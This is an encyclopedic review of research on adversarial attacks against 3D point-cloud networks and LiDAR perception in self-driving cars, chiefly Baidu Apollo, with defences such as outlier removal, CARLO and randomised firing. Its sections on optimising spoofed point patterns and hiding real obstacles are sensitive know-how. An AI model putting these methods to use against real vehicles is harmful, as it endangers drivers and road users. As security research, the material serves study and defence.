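# Bo Li's research on attacks against 3D and LiDAR perception in self-driving cars

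## How self-driving cars perceive in 3D, and who wrote the studies

Bo Li is a computer scientist who studies how machine-learning systems fail when someone deliberately attacks them. Between 2018 and 2021, while on the faculty of the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, she co-wrote three papers on the neural networks that self-driving cars use to interpret 3D measurements of the road. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, which its builders tune on examples until its outputs are mostly right. Li and her co-authors found that an attacker can make these networks misread a scene by altering the measurements or by leaving an object of a particular shape in the road. Readers often group these papers with a fourth, from 2019, which describes using a laser for a similar purpose. Li did not work on that paper, although its authors include two of her regular co-authors,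 Yulong Cao and Chaowei Xiao.

The attacks all target perception, the part of a self-driving system that turns sensor data into a list of objects around the car. The rest of the software relies on that list, so the car may keep driving toward a real obstacle that is missing from it or brake for a listed obstacle that does not exist.

### Laser echoes and point clouds

This work centres on a sensor called LiDAR, short for light detection and ranging. It fires pulses of infrared laser light and times how long each echo takes to return. The distance to a surface is the speed of light, about 300 million metres a second, times the delay, divided by two because the light travels out and back. An echo from a surface 10 metres away returns after about 67 nanoseconds, and each extra nanosecond of delay adds 15 centimetres to the measured distance.

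A LiDAR sensor fires each pulse in a known direction, so the direction and the distance fix one point in space. The sensor fires at many angles to build a point cloud, the set of all points where it measured a surface. In the driving systems discussed here, each point consists of three coordinates and the intensity of the returning light. A LiDAR can produce millions of points a second.

An attacker can alter a photograph only by changing the values of pixels in a fixed grid. A point cloud has no grid, and the number of points varies from scan to scan. Xiang, Qi and Li (2018) observe in *Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds* that an attacker with access to the data can put new points anywhere, so the space of possible attacks is enormous and methods designed for images cannot simply be reused.

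Colour has little effect on where a LiDAR places its points. The stickers and printed patterns that fool cameras don't change the time an echo takes to return, though they might alter the intensity reading. Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Objects Against LiDAR-Based Autonomous Driving Systems*, thought it unclear how anyone could adapt image attacks, which assume natural lighting, to a sensor that emits its own invisible light.

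### One scan through Baidu Apollo

Most of the experiments target Baidu Apollo, an open-source self-driving system led by the Chinese technology company Baidu. It was a convenient choice because anyone can read the code. Apollo also had over 100 partners and mass-production agreements with carmakers including Volvo and Ford, according to the laser paper, *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Zhou and colleagues, 2019). The description of Apollo's LiDAR software below is based on the two 2019 papers. The *Adversarial Objects* paper refers readers to the documentation for version 2.0, so the description may not match what Baidu runs today.

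Suppose a cardboard box half a metre wide is in the lane ahead. The LiDAR scans the scene, and some of its points fall on the box. Apollo first converts all the points to a common coordinate system and compares them with a detailed stored map. A filter then removes points outside the region of interest, such as those on buildings beside the road, but keeps the box's points because the box is in the lane.

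Next Apollo lays a grid of 512 by 512 cells over the scene, as seen from above, and drops each point into the cell beneath it. The grid reaches 60 metres by default. If that means 60 metres in every direction from the car, a cell is about 23 centimetres on a side and the box covers only a handful of them. For each cell the software works out eight features:

- the greatest height of any point in the cell, and the mean height
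- the intensity of the highest point, and the mean intensity
- the number of points
- whether the cell contains any points at all
- the direction and the distance of the cell's centre from the origin of the grid

If three points fall in a cell at heights of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 metres, the network receives a maximum of 0.9, a mean of 0.6 and a count of 3, along with the other five values. It never receives the points themselves, so two quite different arrangements of points can produce the same input. Direction and distance depend only on where the cell is, so an attacker can influence only the other six features.

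The neural network takes in this table of about two million numbers and returns several estimates for every cell. These include *objectness*, the probability that the cell belongs to an obstacle, and *positiveness*, a confidence score for the detection. The network also estimates the object's height, the probability that it is a vehicle, a pedestrian or something else, and the offset from the cell to the centre of the object the cell seems to belong to.

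Hand-written code handles the remaining steps. It ignores every cell whose objectness is 0.5 or less. It links the other cells into clusters by following their centre offsets, and keeps a cluster only if the average positiveness of its cells is above 0.1. The *Adversarial Objects* paper adds that the cluster must contain more than three LiDAR points, a condition the laser paper does not mention. To choose a label, the code adds up the class probabilities over all the cells in the cluster. The box builder then fits a 3D box around the original points. A tracker compares successive scans and adds each object's speed, acceleration and rate of turn. Two other modules use the resulting list, one to predict where the objects will go and the other to decide whether the car should stop, yield or change lane.

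The thresholds give an attacker a specific target. If the average positiveness of our box falls from 0.6 to 0.09, the system drops the box from its list, even though the LiDAR measured it correctly and the points are still in memory. To create a false obstacle, an attacker must instead push a cluster above both thresholds.

Many cars also carry cameras, and sensor fusion combines the camera's results with the LiDAR's into one list of objects. Some systems use fixed rules to match the two sets of detections and decide which takes priority. Others train a neural network to merge them, sometimes at an intermediate stage before either sensor's detections are final. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, point out that the security case for fusion assumes at least one sensor will be right at any given moment, and they try to break that assumption.

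### How an attacker finds the right change

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a trained model give a wrong answer. Random damage usually doesn't work, so the attacker searches for a small, or at least plausible, change that alters the model's answer.

The papers mostly conduct this search in the same way. Call the original input *x* and the altered one *x′*. The attacker looks for the *x′* that minimises

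attack loss(*x′*) + λ · *D*(*x*, *x′*)

The attack loss gets smaller as the model approaches the answer the attacker wants. *D* measures how far the altered input has moved from the original. The weight λ sets how much *D* counts relative to the attack loss. A larger λ makes the alteration harder to notice but the attack less likely to work. Each paper defines the two terms to suit its purpose. For a printed object, for example, *D* includes a penalty on rough surfaces, because a jagged shape would look odd and be hard to make.

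To minimise the sum, the attacker usually uses its gradient, which measures how a tiny change to each input number affects the sum. The computer adjusts all the numbers in the direction that lowers the sum, recalculates and repeats, often thousands of times. Apollo's grid interferes with this because moving a point one centimetre within its cell doesn't change the count, so the gradient for that feature is zero. When the point crosses into the next cell, the count jumps by one. The attacks in both papers on printed objects needed smooth substitutes for this step, so the grid is an inconvenience for attackers but not much of a defence.

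Following the gradient normally requires full knowledge of the model, and an attack designed with that knowledge is called *white-box*. In a *black-box* attack, the attacker lacks that knowledge and has to learn from the model's responses, for instance by trying many variants and making new ones from the best. The experiments on driving systems mainly assume white-box access. That assumption holds for Apollo, whose code is public, but it is a bigger one for a closed commercial system. Cao and colleagues defend it in the fusion paper by saying that an attacker could buy or rent a car and reverse-engineer its perception software, as other researchers had done with Tesla's Autopilot. That is a reasonable defense, though reverse-engineering would mean much more work for the attacker.

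An attack designed for one model sometimes works on another, which researchers call *transfer*. If transfer is strong, an attacker can develop an attack entirely on an open system and then try it on a closed one. Transfer results therefore matter a great deal for cars whose software nobody outside the company has examined.

A *targeted* attack succeeds only if the model gives the wrong answer the attacker chose, such as calling a bottle a chair. An *untargeted* attack succeeds with any wrong answer and is therefore easier, which is why Xiang and colleagues tested only targeted ones. In a driving system, the natural goals are to hide an object, change its label, or add one that is not there. Each paper reports an attack success rate, the share of trials in which the attack reached its stated goal. Because the goals differ, a 75% rate in one paper cannot be compared directly with a 99% rate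 in another.

### Data, light and objects

Where the attacker gets in also matters a great deal. Attackers have the most freedom when they can edit the stored point cloud directly, as Xiang and colleagues do. They allow themselves to move any point or add new ones anywhere, but not to delete any. This requires no laser or printer, only access to the data. That access would be hard to get on a real road, and someone who had it could presumably crash the car in simpler ways. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that how to carry out their point-adding attack in the real world is still an open question.

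An attacker can instead spoof the LiDAR, which means sending light into the sensor so that it records points where there is no surface or misses real ones. This works because the sensor calculates distance from an echo's arrival time, and a well-timed pulse from another laser can register as an echo. The attacker doesn't have to touch the car, but needs a light detector to pick up the LiDAR's pulses, electronics to add the right delay, and a laser that stays aimed at the sensor as the car moves. Even then, the attacker controls only a limited number of points within a narrow angle, far fewer than someone editing a file.

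The remaining option is to change the physical scene instead of interfering with the sensor. The attacker designs an object, 3D-prints it and leaves it on the road. This requires no electronics, and the attacker doesn't need to be present when the car arrives. However, the attacker gives up control over individual points. Every point must lie where a laser beam meets the object's surface, so denting one part of the surface can shift several points at once, and the beams land in different places as the car approaches. The object is also so small compared with the scene that, in the *Adversarial Objects* experiments, Cao and colleagues could manipulate less than 2% of the space that the LiDAR software processes. Shape has a major advantage over stickers and lasers because it affects both the camera image and the point cloud.

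### The authors

| Paper | Authors | Publication | Li's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiang and colleagues, *Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds* | Chong Xiang, Charles R. Qi, Bo Li | CVPR, June 2019 | Last author |
| Cao and colleagues, *Adversarial Objects* | Yulong Cao, Chaowei Xiao, Dawei Yang, Bo Li and three others | Preprint, July 2019 | Last author |
| Cao and colleagues, *Adversarial Sensor Attack* | Yulong Cao, Chaowei Xiao and seven others | CCS, November 2019 | None |
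| Cao and colleagues, *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* | Yulong Cao, Ningfei Wang, Chaowei Xiao, Dawei Yang, Bo Li and four others | IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, 2021 | Last author |

CVPR is a leading conference on computer vision, and CCS and the IEEE symposium are leading conferences on computer security. Xiang and colleagues posted their paper online in September 2018, nine months before CVPR. In this field, the last author listed on a paper is often the senior researcher who supervised it, though the papers do not describe what Li contributed.

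The confusion over the laser paper is understandable because Cao and Xiao, both then at the University of Michigan, worked on it in the same year as *Adversarial Objects*, and both papers attack Apollo's LiDAR software. Qi Alfred Chen of the University of California, Irvine, worked on both the laser paper and the 2021 one. Apollo is Baidu's software, and two people at Baidu Research co-wrote *Adversarial Objects*.

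Before working on LiDAR, Li worked on cameras and helped make a stop sign with stickers that image classifiers mistook for a different sign. In 2020, MIT Technology Review's speaker profile, *Bo Li*, listed her as an assistant professor of computer science at the University of Illinois. By March 2026, the university's *Bo Li* directory page listed her as an associate professor in its Siebel School of Computing and Data Science.

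Li co-founded Virtue AI, a startup that sells security tools for AI systems. In June 2026, Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026) reported that she and two of her co-founders, Dawn Song and Sanmi Koyejo, were joining Meta Superintelligence Labs. On 2 October, Gold (2026) reported for Semafor in *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI* that the arrangement had ended. A Korean account of that story by 전 (2026), *메타, AI 안전 전문가들 영입 3개월 만에 해고*, says that Meta dismissed staff it had hired from Virtue AI and that a spokesman blamed a clash of working styles. It names Li among the people hired in June but does not say who lost their jobs, so it leaves open whether she is still at Meta.

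## Digital experiments: altering point clouds by computation

Xiang and colleagues worked entirely on stored data. They converted computer models of everyday objects into point clouds and searched for changes that would make a neural network misclassify the objects. As far as they knew, nobody had yet studied such attacks extensively on networks that process 3D data directly.

Attacks designed for images were little help because point clouds have no pixel grid and an attacker can add points anywhere. Image attacks also keep their changes small by comparing each altered pixel with the original, but if an attacker adds 50 points to a cloud of 1,024, those 50 have no originals to compare them with. Xiang and colleagues therefore needed new ways to search for changes and to measure how noticeable they are.

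### PointNet and its critical points

They attacked PointNet, a widely used network that classifies an object directly from the coordinates of its points. Qi, Su and colleagues (2016) introduced it in *PointNet*, and Charles Qi, the lead author, later co-wrote the attack paper with Li.

PointNet runs the same small network on each point separately, turning the point's three coordinates into 1,024 numbers called features. It then applies *max pooling*, which keeps the highest value of each feature across all points and discards the rest. The remaining layers convert these 1,024 maxima into a score for each class. The order of the points doesn't affect the scores, because a maximum doesn't depend on order.

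Suppose there were only two features and three points, with values A (0.2, 0.9), B (0.7, 0.1) and C (0.5, 0.4). The maximum is 0.7 for the first feature, from B, and 0.9 for the second, from A. Deleting C would not change the output. Qi and colleagues call points like A and B *critical points*. They proved that a set of critical points no larger than the number of features determines the network's output. In their plots, these points roughly trace the skeleton of the object.

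This makes PointNet resistant to random damage. Removing half the points lowered its accuracy by only 2.4 to 3.8 percentage points. Its accuracy also stayed above 80% when a fifth of the points were random outliers, if its training data had included outliers. But an attacker chooses where to place points. A new point with features (0.95, 0.3) would replace B's 0.7, and the gradient helps the attacker find a position that produces such values.

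### Four ways to alter an object

Xiang and colleagues used the general objective of an attack loss plus a weighted distance. Their attack loss is how far the attacker's target class scores below the highest-scoring other class, and it is zero once the target class is ahead.

In the simplest attack, Xiang and colleagues shifted existing points. Because every shifted point has an original, they could measure the change with the ordinary L2 distance, the square root of the sum of the squared movements. They report in their supplement that, on objects scaled to fit a ball of radius 1, about 80% of the points moved less than 0.005 and most of the others moved less than 0.03. If the ball had a radius of one metre, those distances would be 5 millimetres and 3 centimetres.

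They also added scattered points, using a method they call *initialize-and-shift*. The attacker places the new points on top of existing critical points, where they change nothing, and then moves them by optimisation. Starting from the critical points avoids searching all of 3D space for good positions. Points that barely move don't alter the shape, so the attacker discards them.

The researchers tried two distance measures to keep the scattered points close to the object. Both use the squared distance from each added point to its nearest original point. The Hausdorff distance is the largest of these values, and the Chamfer measure is their average. If three added points have squared distances of 0.0001, 0.0001 and 0.01, the Hausdorff distance is 0.01 and the Chamfer measure is 0.0034.

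The choice of distance measure affects what the altered object looks like. Hausdorff distance depends only on the point farthest from the surface, so other points can lie equally far away without increasing it. Chamfer distance is an average, so every point away from the surface increases it, but a single distant point has less effect. The results fit this. The attack added an average of 88 points with Hausdorff and 51 with Chamfer, while the farthest point was 0.18 from the surface with Hausdorff and 0.42 with Chamfer.

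The other two attacks confine the new points to one, two or three small regions. To get a bottle classified as a chair, for example, the attacker takes eight chairs and finds the 32 most important critical points of each. The clustering algorithm DBSCAN then groups these 256 points where they lie close together and discards the isolated ones. The largest groups mark the "vulnerable regions", where extra points are most likely to push the classification towards "chair".

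In the cluster attack, 32 points start in each region, and the optimisation pulls them into a compact ball near the bottle. In the object attack, the attacker takes a 64-point model airplane, shrinks it to three-tenths of its size, places it there and deforms it slightly. Xiang and colleagues argue that people would ignore a small, familiar shape near the bottle. They support this with pictures but report no test with human viewers.

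### Results, and how far they reach

The objects came from ModelNet40, a collection of 12,311 computer-aided design models in 40 categories. Xiang and colleagues sampled 1,024 points from the surface of each. They picked 25 test objects from each of the ten largest categories, which include chairs, bottles, toilets and airplanes, and tried to get each of these 250 objects misclassified as each of the other nine categories. That made 2,250 victim-target pairs for every attack.

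| Attack | Success over all pairs | Success on the hardest pair of categories |
|---|---|---|
| Shifting points | 100% | 100% |
| Adding scattered points | 100% | 100% |
| Adding one cluster | 78.8% | 4% |
| Adding two clusters | 98.2% | 64% |
| Adding three clusters | 99.3% | 80% |
| Adding one small airplane | 54.6% | 8% |
| Adding two small airplanes | 93.8% | 20% |
| Adding three small airplanes | 97.3% | 56% |

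The abstract gives a success rate "higher than 99%" for all targeted attacks, but this holds only for shifted points, scattered points and three clusters. Each pair of categories has 25 objects, so 4% means a single cluster worked on one object out of 25. The single clusters were also large, with an average width of 0.54, compared with 0.18 when the attacker could use three. The lower rows are more informative about physical attacks than the 100% figures, because a real object takes up one compact region and can't scatter points over another object's surface.

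Even those rows come from experiments that differ greatly from driving and include no road scenes. ModelNet40 objects are complete shapes with points on every side and nothing around them. A LiDAR measures only the surfaces facing it, and its scan also includes the road and other objects. PointNet receives the object already separated from its surroundings, whereas a driving system has to find it first. The authors chose airplanes to imitate small drones that an attacker might hover around an object, but they didn't test this physically.

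### Transfer to other networks

Hardly any of Xiang's attacks made other networks output the intended wrong label, so Xiang and colleagues counted any wrong label as a success. By that measure, between 1.9% and 16.9% of the attacks worked on PointNet++ and DGCNN, two later networks that also use the arrangement of neighbouring points. On another PointNet trained from different random starting values, the rate was 5.5% to 7.8% for shifted and scattered points, 39.2% for three airplanes and 48.3% for three clusters. Clusters may transfer better because they sit where the target class has real distinguishing features.

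The authors suspected that weak transfer was a property of 3D networks and might offer a defence. They tested this on handwritten digits by turning each image into 256 points and giving them to PointNet. At one attack strength, an ordinary image network scored 18.7% and PointNet scored 96.8%. However, converting the images to pure black and white raised the image network's score to 86.2%, and the attacks had been designed for the image network, not PointNet. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that PointNet would resist an attacker who targeted it.

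Later work suggests that the weak transfer was at least partly due to the early attacks themselves. *AdvPC* (Hamdi, Rojas and colleagues, 2019) required the altered object to fool a network both before and after it was rebuilt by an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce normal shapes. This discourages changes that exploit the quirks of one classifier. Attacks designed on DGCNN reduced PointNet's accuracy to 76.5%, compared with 89.4% for a method very similar to Xiang's. The gain was much smaller in the other direction. DGCNN still classified 91.0% of objects correctly after an attack designed on PointNet, compared with 93.7% with no attack.

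Transfer has since improved but is still far from reliable. In *Rethinking Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Point Clouds from a Compact Subspace Perspective*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared attacks designed on PointNet. The attack labeled 3D-Adv, the usual name for Xiang's method, fooled three newer networks 1.3% to 4.9% of the time. A more recent method, PF-Attack, fooled them 23.4% to 38.2% of the time, and its success rate reached 40.3% to 47.1% on scans of real objects. These tests let each coordinate move by up to 0.18, several times farther than most points moved in Xiang's shifting attack, so the attacker may have to accept a more visible change.

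The exact figures can differ between papers. *Topo-ADV* (2026) reports a 6.8% success rate for 3D-Adv when it transfers from PointNet to DGCNN, where Tang and colleagues found 1.4%, although the two papers give identical numbers for three other attacks. Topo-ADV's own method reached 22.9%, so most attempts still fail on a network the attacker hasn't seen.

### Defences and adaptive attacks

Many of Xiang's altered points stick out from the surface, which suggests a simple defence. *DUP-Net* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2018) measures each point's average distance to its two nearest neighbours and deletes any point whose average is more than 1.1 standard deviations above the mean for the whole cloud. If the mean were 0.05 and the standard deviation 0.02, any point with an average distance above 0.072 would be deleted. A neural network then fills in the surface with new points.

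PointNet's accuracy on Xiang's shifted clouds rose from 0.7% to 84.5%, close to its 88.3% on clean objects. Against scattered points, accuracy reached only 61% to 63%. Against three clusters, DUP-Net scored 87.6%, while deleting 500 points at random scored 92.0%. A filter for isolated points can miss clustered points because they are close together.

Zhou and colleagues believed that an attacker would struggle to get around the deletion step because it has no usable gradient. Sun, Koenig and colleagues (2020), whose team included Yulong Cao and Qi Alfred Chen, tested that belief in *On Adversarial Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Classification under Adaptive Attacks*, using attacks designed with the defence in mind. At each step they checked which points the filter would delete, treated that choice as fixed, and followed the gradient through the remaining points. DUP-Net's accuracy fell from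 84.5% to zero. The average size of the changes, measured by L2 distance, roughly doubled from 0.77 to 1.62, though the team judged them almost impossible to see.

Sun and colleagues had more success with *adversarial training*, which means including attacked examples in the training data. PointNet's max pooling made this training less effective. For each feature, only the point with the highest value receives a training signal, so the network learns nothing from most points. Replacing max pooling with a step that sorts the values and applies learned weights raised accuracy under attack from 18.5% to 47.0%.

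Recent defences have done much better in published tests. In *APC*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to undo the attack before classification by calculating a correction for every point. They tested it against eleven attacks, including three of Xiang's. The table gives PointNet's accuracy on ModelNet40.

| Attack | No defence | Outlier removal | APC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiang: added points | 0.0% | 80.9% | 86.4% |
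| Xiang: clusters | 0.2% | 84.3% | 86.3% |
| Xiang: shifted points | 0.0% | 85.4% | 86.6% |
| AdvPC | 0.0% | 44.7% | 81.5% |
| HiT (2024), which hides changes in complex areas | 0.9% | 16.7% | 85.9% |
| Average of all eleven | 6.0% | 65.8% | 84.7% |

Outlier removal still stops Xiang's attacks but fails against newer ones that keep points near the surface. *PWAVEP* (2026) also describes it as less effective than it used to be. APC also takes only 0.002 seconds per object. But the attacks in this comparison target the classifier without APC in front of it. DUP-Net scored almost the same as APC against attacks of that kind before Sun and colleagues reduced its score to zero. APC's corrections come from an ordinary neural network, and an attacker could presumably follow the gradient through it, so APC needs to be tested against attacks designed with knowledge of the defence.

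Defences can also damage unattacked data. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on 3D Point Cloud Classification* (2023) explains that IF-Defense removes outliers, estimates the object's surface and spreads the points evenly over it. It works well on clean computer models. But Jung and colleagues tested it on real scans with gaps and noise, which are much more like a car's LiDAR data, and found that it cut PointNet's accuracy on unattacked objects from 80.4% to 43.3%.

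### Certified robustness

Testing a defence against known attacks can't rule out a better attack. In *TPC*, Chu, Li and Li (2022) developed a way to *certify* a model's answer, which means proving that no change within a stated range can alter it. The changes they consider are transformations of the whole object, such as rotating, twisting and tapering.

The method, called smoothing, applies many random transformations to the object and averages the class probabilities that the network gives. If one class is far enough ahead, the average can't change much when an attacker transforms the object a little first. For rotation or twisting about a vertical axis, the guaranteed range is

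(σ / 2) · (Φ⁻¹(*p*A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*B))

where σ is the spread of the random transformations, *p*A and *p*B are the probabilities of the leading class and the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the range is about 1.28σ. If σ is 20 degrees, no rotation of up to about 25 degrees can change the answer. In practice the method estimates the probabilities from samples, so the guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence.

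Chu and colleagues certified correct answers on 83.8% of test objects for twists of up to 20 degrees, compared with 20.3% for the previous best method. They certified 69.2% for rotations of up to 10 degrees about any axis.

They also certified small point shifts. With 256 points per object, 77.3% of answers were safe against any shift with a total L2 distance of up to 0.1. Xiang's shifting attack needed an average of 0.30, and only its easiest pair of categories, at 0.087, would fall within that limit. The comparison is rough because Xiang used 1,024 points. TPC's transformations also keep the number of points fixed, so its certificates don't cover added points or clusters. Other researchers have certified networks against a limited number of added or removed points. According to Jung and colleagues, smoothing defences of that kind need between 100 and 10,000 runs of the network per object,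 which is a lot of computation for a car that must classify everything around it in real time.

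## Laser experiments: making a car perceive an obstacle that is not there

The attacks on stored point clouds assume that the attacker can edit the data. In the laser study, which Li did not co-write, Cao and colleagues instead tried to add false points from outside the car. They wanted Baidu Apollo to detect a nonexistent obstacle about 5 metres ahead, close enough to force an immediate reaction.

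Earlier researchers had already spoofed LiDAR with delayed laser pulses. In 2015 Jonathan Petit and colleagues replayed a LiDAR's own pulses back to it, but they could only create points farther away than their spoofing device. Because a LiDAR fires in a fixed order, later attackers could use one cycle to predict when the next pulses would leave and place false points closer to the car than the device.

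### Simple spoofing failed

Cao and colleagues first tested their laser indoors on a stationary Velodyne VLP-16, a LiDAR with 16 vertically stacked lasers. They could create about 100 false points, compared with ten in earlier work, but only about 60 appeared reliably. All of them fell within a horizontal angle of 8 degrees. At a range of 5 metres, that covers about 70 centimetres, much less than the width of a car.

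The researchers then added spoofed points to scans that Baidu's team had recorded on the road, and ran Apollo's perception software on the result. Apollo reported no obstacle when they replayed patterns from their own bench tests and from the earlier work, when they tried their own pattern at 100 angles around the car, or when they generated 100 random patterns of 160 points each, 4 to 6 metres away.

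The random patterns failed even though they had more points than the laser could reliably produce. The attacker therefore needed both enough points and an arrangement that Apollo's neural network would detect as an obstacle.

### Searching for a pattern that works

The search starts with a pattern recorded in a bench test. The attacker can rotate it around the LiDAR, move it nearer or farther, and stretch or shrink its height. The attacker therefore chooses only three numbers, whereas Xiang and colleagues could adjust every point's coordinates separately. This restriction keeps the pattern close to what the laser can produce.

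For each cell of Apollo's grid, the attack loss is

1 − positiveness × objectness

with the most weight on cells near the place where the attacker wants the obstacle. These are the two scores that Apollo compares with its thresholds. A cell with a positiveness of 0.1 and an objectness of 0.5 contributes 0.95 before weighting. If the scores rise to 0.8 and 0.9, the contribution falls to 0.28.

The researchers also had to calculate how false points would change the table of features that enters the network. Suppose a cell holds three real points with a mean height of 0.2 metres, and the attacker adds two with a mean height of 1.2 metres. The count becomes five and the mean height 0.6 metres. When the pattern of false points moves by a fraction of a cell, the calculation blends the values of neighbouring cells, which gives the optimiser a gradient.

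Even so, the optimiser often got stuck because the loss was bumpy over short distances and nearly flat over long ones. Small steps ended in a nearby dip, and large steps went in unhelpful directions. Cao and colleagues therefore ran the optimiser from many combinations of rotation and distance around the target position.

### Results from one short drive

With 60 points, the improved search made Apollo report an obstacle 2 to 8 metres ahead in about 75% of 300 scans. The average success rate across attacks with 20, 40 and 60 points rose from 18.9% with the plain optimiser to 43.3% with the improved search. This is a 2.3-fold increase, although Cao and colleagues report it as 2.65-fold. Apollo classified every false obstacle as a vehicle, although the attack loss did not specify that class.

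All 300 scans came from one 30-second recording on local roads in Sunnyvale, California. The sensor took about ten scans a second, so neighbouring scans show almost the same scene, and the set is much weaker evidence than scans of 300 separate places would be. The recording came from a 64-laser sensor, while the bench tests used a 16-laser one. The authors argue that the two work on the same principle, but they did not fire a laser at the 64-laser sensor.

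A real attacker couldn't calculate a new pattern for every scan, so the team tried each successful pattern on the next 15 scans, about 1.5 seconds of driving. With 60 points, the patterns worked more than 75% of the time on average. The team also recorded the laser's output five more times and applied the same rotation, movement and height change to each recording. With 60 points, the attack succeeded 90% of the time, so small variations in the laser usually didn't stop it from working. Both tests left out the scans for which the search had failed.

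Sixty spoofed points were enough partly because Apollo counted real reflections from the road as part of the false obstacle. Apollo listed 283 points for one such obstacle, of which only 20 were spoofed and the other 263 came from the road. The grid keeps only a few height statistics for each cell, so a high false point can make the ground beneath it look like part of an object. Cao and colleagues suggest removing ground reflections before the network receives the data, or giving the network more information about height.

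### From a false obstacle to a braking car

The researchers fed altered scans into Sim-control, Baidu's tool for replaying recorded drives, to see how Apollo would react. In one scenario, a car travelling at 43 km/h came to a stop within a second. In another, a car waiting at a red light stayed still after the light turned green. Apollo can steer around a stationary obstacle, but by default it needs 15 metres to do so, and the false obstacle was too close.

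Sim-control has no model of vehicle physics, so the simulated car does exactly what the software plans. Stopping from 43 km/h in one second requires a deceleration of about 12 metres per second squared, or 1.2 times gravity. Ordinary tyres usually can't provide that much braking, even on a dry road. A real car would take longer to stop, but the plan could still make it brake dangerously.

The input was also a continuous run of scans in which the attack had already succeeded. The simulation therefore tested how Apollo responds to a persistent false obstacle, but not whether a laser could produce one on the road. The authors did not attack a moving car, and they acknowledge that aiming at one would be difficult. The frozen-car scenario is more plausible in this respect because the target stays still.

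### Other detectors and software defences

Li did not co-write the main follow-up studies either, although Yulong Cao worked on several. In *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020), Sun, Cao and colleagues tested whether the attack would transfer to other detectors. They made 20 optimised patterns that fooled Apollo 5.0, but none of them worked on PointPillars or PointRCNN.

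Sun and colleagues then found a weakness that all three detectors shared. A real car just ahead produces about 2,000 points, but the detectors also have to recognise cars that produce far fewer because they are distant or partly hidden. They took the points of 100 partly hidden cars and moved them to 5 to 8 metres ahead, with nothing blocking the view. All three detectors still reported every car, usually with almost the same confidence. The same happened with 100 distant cars. One pattern that fooled all three detectors had only 38 points.

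This gave them a black-box attack, in which an attacker could copy a car's sparse points from a public dataset, or generate them from a 3D model, without knowing anything about the network. With more than 60 points, the attack succeeded over 80% of the time on all three detectors, across about 15,000 recorded scans. Most of the testing was digital. The team produced only two finely controlled patterns with a real laser, then added them to recorded scans, as Cao and colleagues had done.

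Sun and colleagues proposed two defences. The first, CARLO, uses the fact that a solid car blocks light. If a reported car consists of 60 scattered points, many laser beams must have passed through it and hit something behind. CARLO compares the number of points behind the reported box with the total in that direction, and only if the result is unclear does it run a slower check for empty space inside the box. It takes about 8.5 milliseconds per vehicle and reduced the average attack success rate to 5.5%. The second defence, SVF, retrains the detector with an added view of the scene from the sensor's position, where it is easier to recognise that a reported car is not blocking the laser. SVF reduced the rate to 2.3%.

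Sun and colleagues also tried attacks designed to get past each defence, and these failed. But a later paper, *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), reports that CARLO protects against false cars only when they appear close ahead, and that it is vulnerable to attacks that hide real objects. SVF also worked close ahead, but it requires a redesigned network, which isn't feasible for every detector. Both defences rely on the attacker being able to inject only a few points, and Sun and colleagues conceded that both might fail against someone who could inject about 1,500.

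### Newer sensors

Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023) overcame that limit in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*. With improved laser equipment, they placed more than 6,000 false points across more than 80 degrees of a VLP-16's scan and could draw the outline of a whole car. Each point was off by about 10 centimetres, and the entire shape shifted by about 35 centimetres between scans. An attacker with this much control no longer needs to exploit a weakness in the neural network, because the false car has as many points as a real one.

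However, the VLP-16 is an old design. Sato and colleagues studied nine LiDAR models, and the VLP-16 was the only one on which they found that an attacker could inject a chosen pattern. Another early Velodyne sensor fires two lasers at once, so false points appear in pairs at the same distance. The newer models have features that obstruct spoofing, although their makers added them mainly to stop LiDARs from interfering with one another.

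The most useful feature is *randomised firing*, in which the LiDAR varies the time between pulses. The attacker can't predict when the next pulse will leave, so false points appear at the wrong distances. On the five sensors with this feature, the typical error ranged from 1.5 metres to 110 metres, enough to scatter the points of a false car along the laser beams.

Sato and colleagues then simulated how much this would help. They applied the measured errors to a false car at 15 distances and gave the results to versions of PointPillars trained on different data.

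| Training data | Attack success without randomised firing | Average success with randomised firing |
|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 100% | 30% |
| Lyft | 100% | 90% |
| nuScenes | 100% | 100% |
| Waymo | 100% | 16% |
| Apollo | 88% | 10% |

The sensor's protection depends heavily on the software that processes its data. The versions trained on Lyft and nuScenes data could detect a car from as few as ten points, so even a badly scattered pattern was enough to make them perceive one. That sensitivity also made them better at detecting real cars that an attacker tried to hide.

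Another defence is *pulse fingerprinting*. The one sensor in the study that used it, the Hesai XT32, appears to send pulses in pairs and accept an echo only if the gap between the two matches. An attacker firing pulses at random still produced 113 false points, because some gaps matched by coincidence. In the simulations, 100 randomly chosen points from a false car were usually enough for a detection, and the attack's success fell by only 3% on average. A longer sequence of pulses would be harder to match, but eye-safety rules limit the total laser power. Splitting that power among four pulses would quarter the power of each and roughly halve the sensor's range. Randomising the times at which the sensor fires avoids this loss of range, and Sato and colleagues recommend it for future LiDARs.

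Their sample did not include the private sensors on Waymo's robotaxis or LiDARs that use longer-wavelength light, so these results may not apply to them.

### Hiding real obstacles from a moving car

Lasers can also remove real objects from the scan. In *You Can't See Me*, Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2022) created false echoes very close to the sensor. The LiDAR normally keeps only the strongest echo in each direction, so the false echo replaces the real one. The software then discards the false echo because it ignores points closer than a minimum distance. The attacker doesn't have to arrange the false points into a particular shape or know which neural network the car uses.

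This team also tested the attack on a car moving at 5 km/h, where it removed at least 90% of an obstacle's points 92.7% of the time. The team proposed two ways to detect the missing data. The better one caught every attack in the team's tests and raised a false alarm in 0.02% of normal cases.

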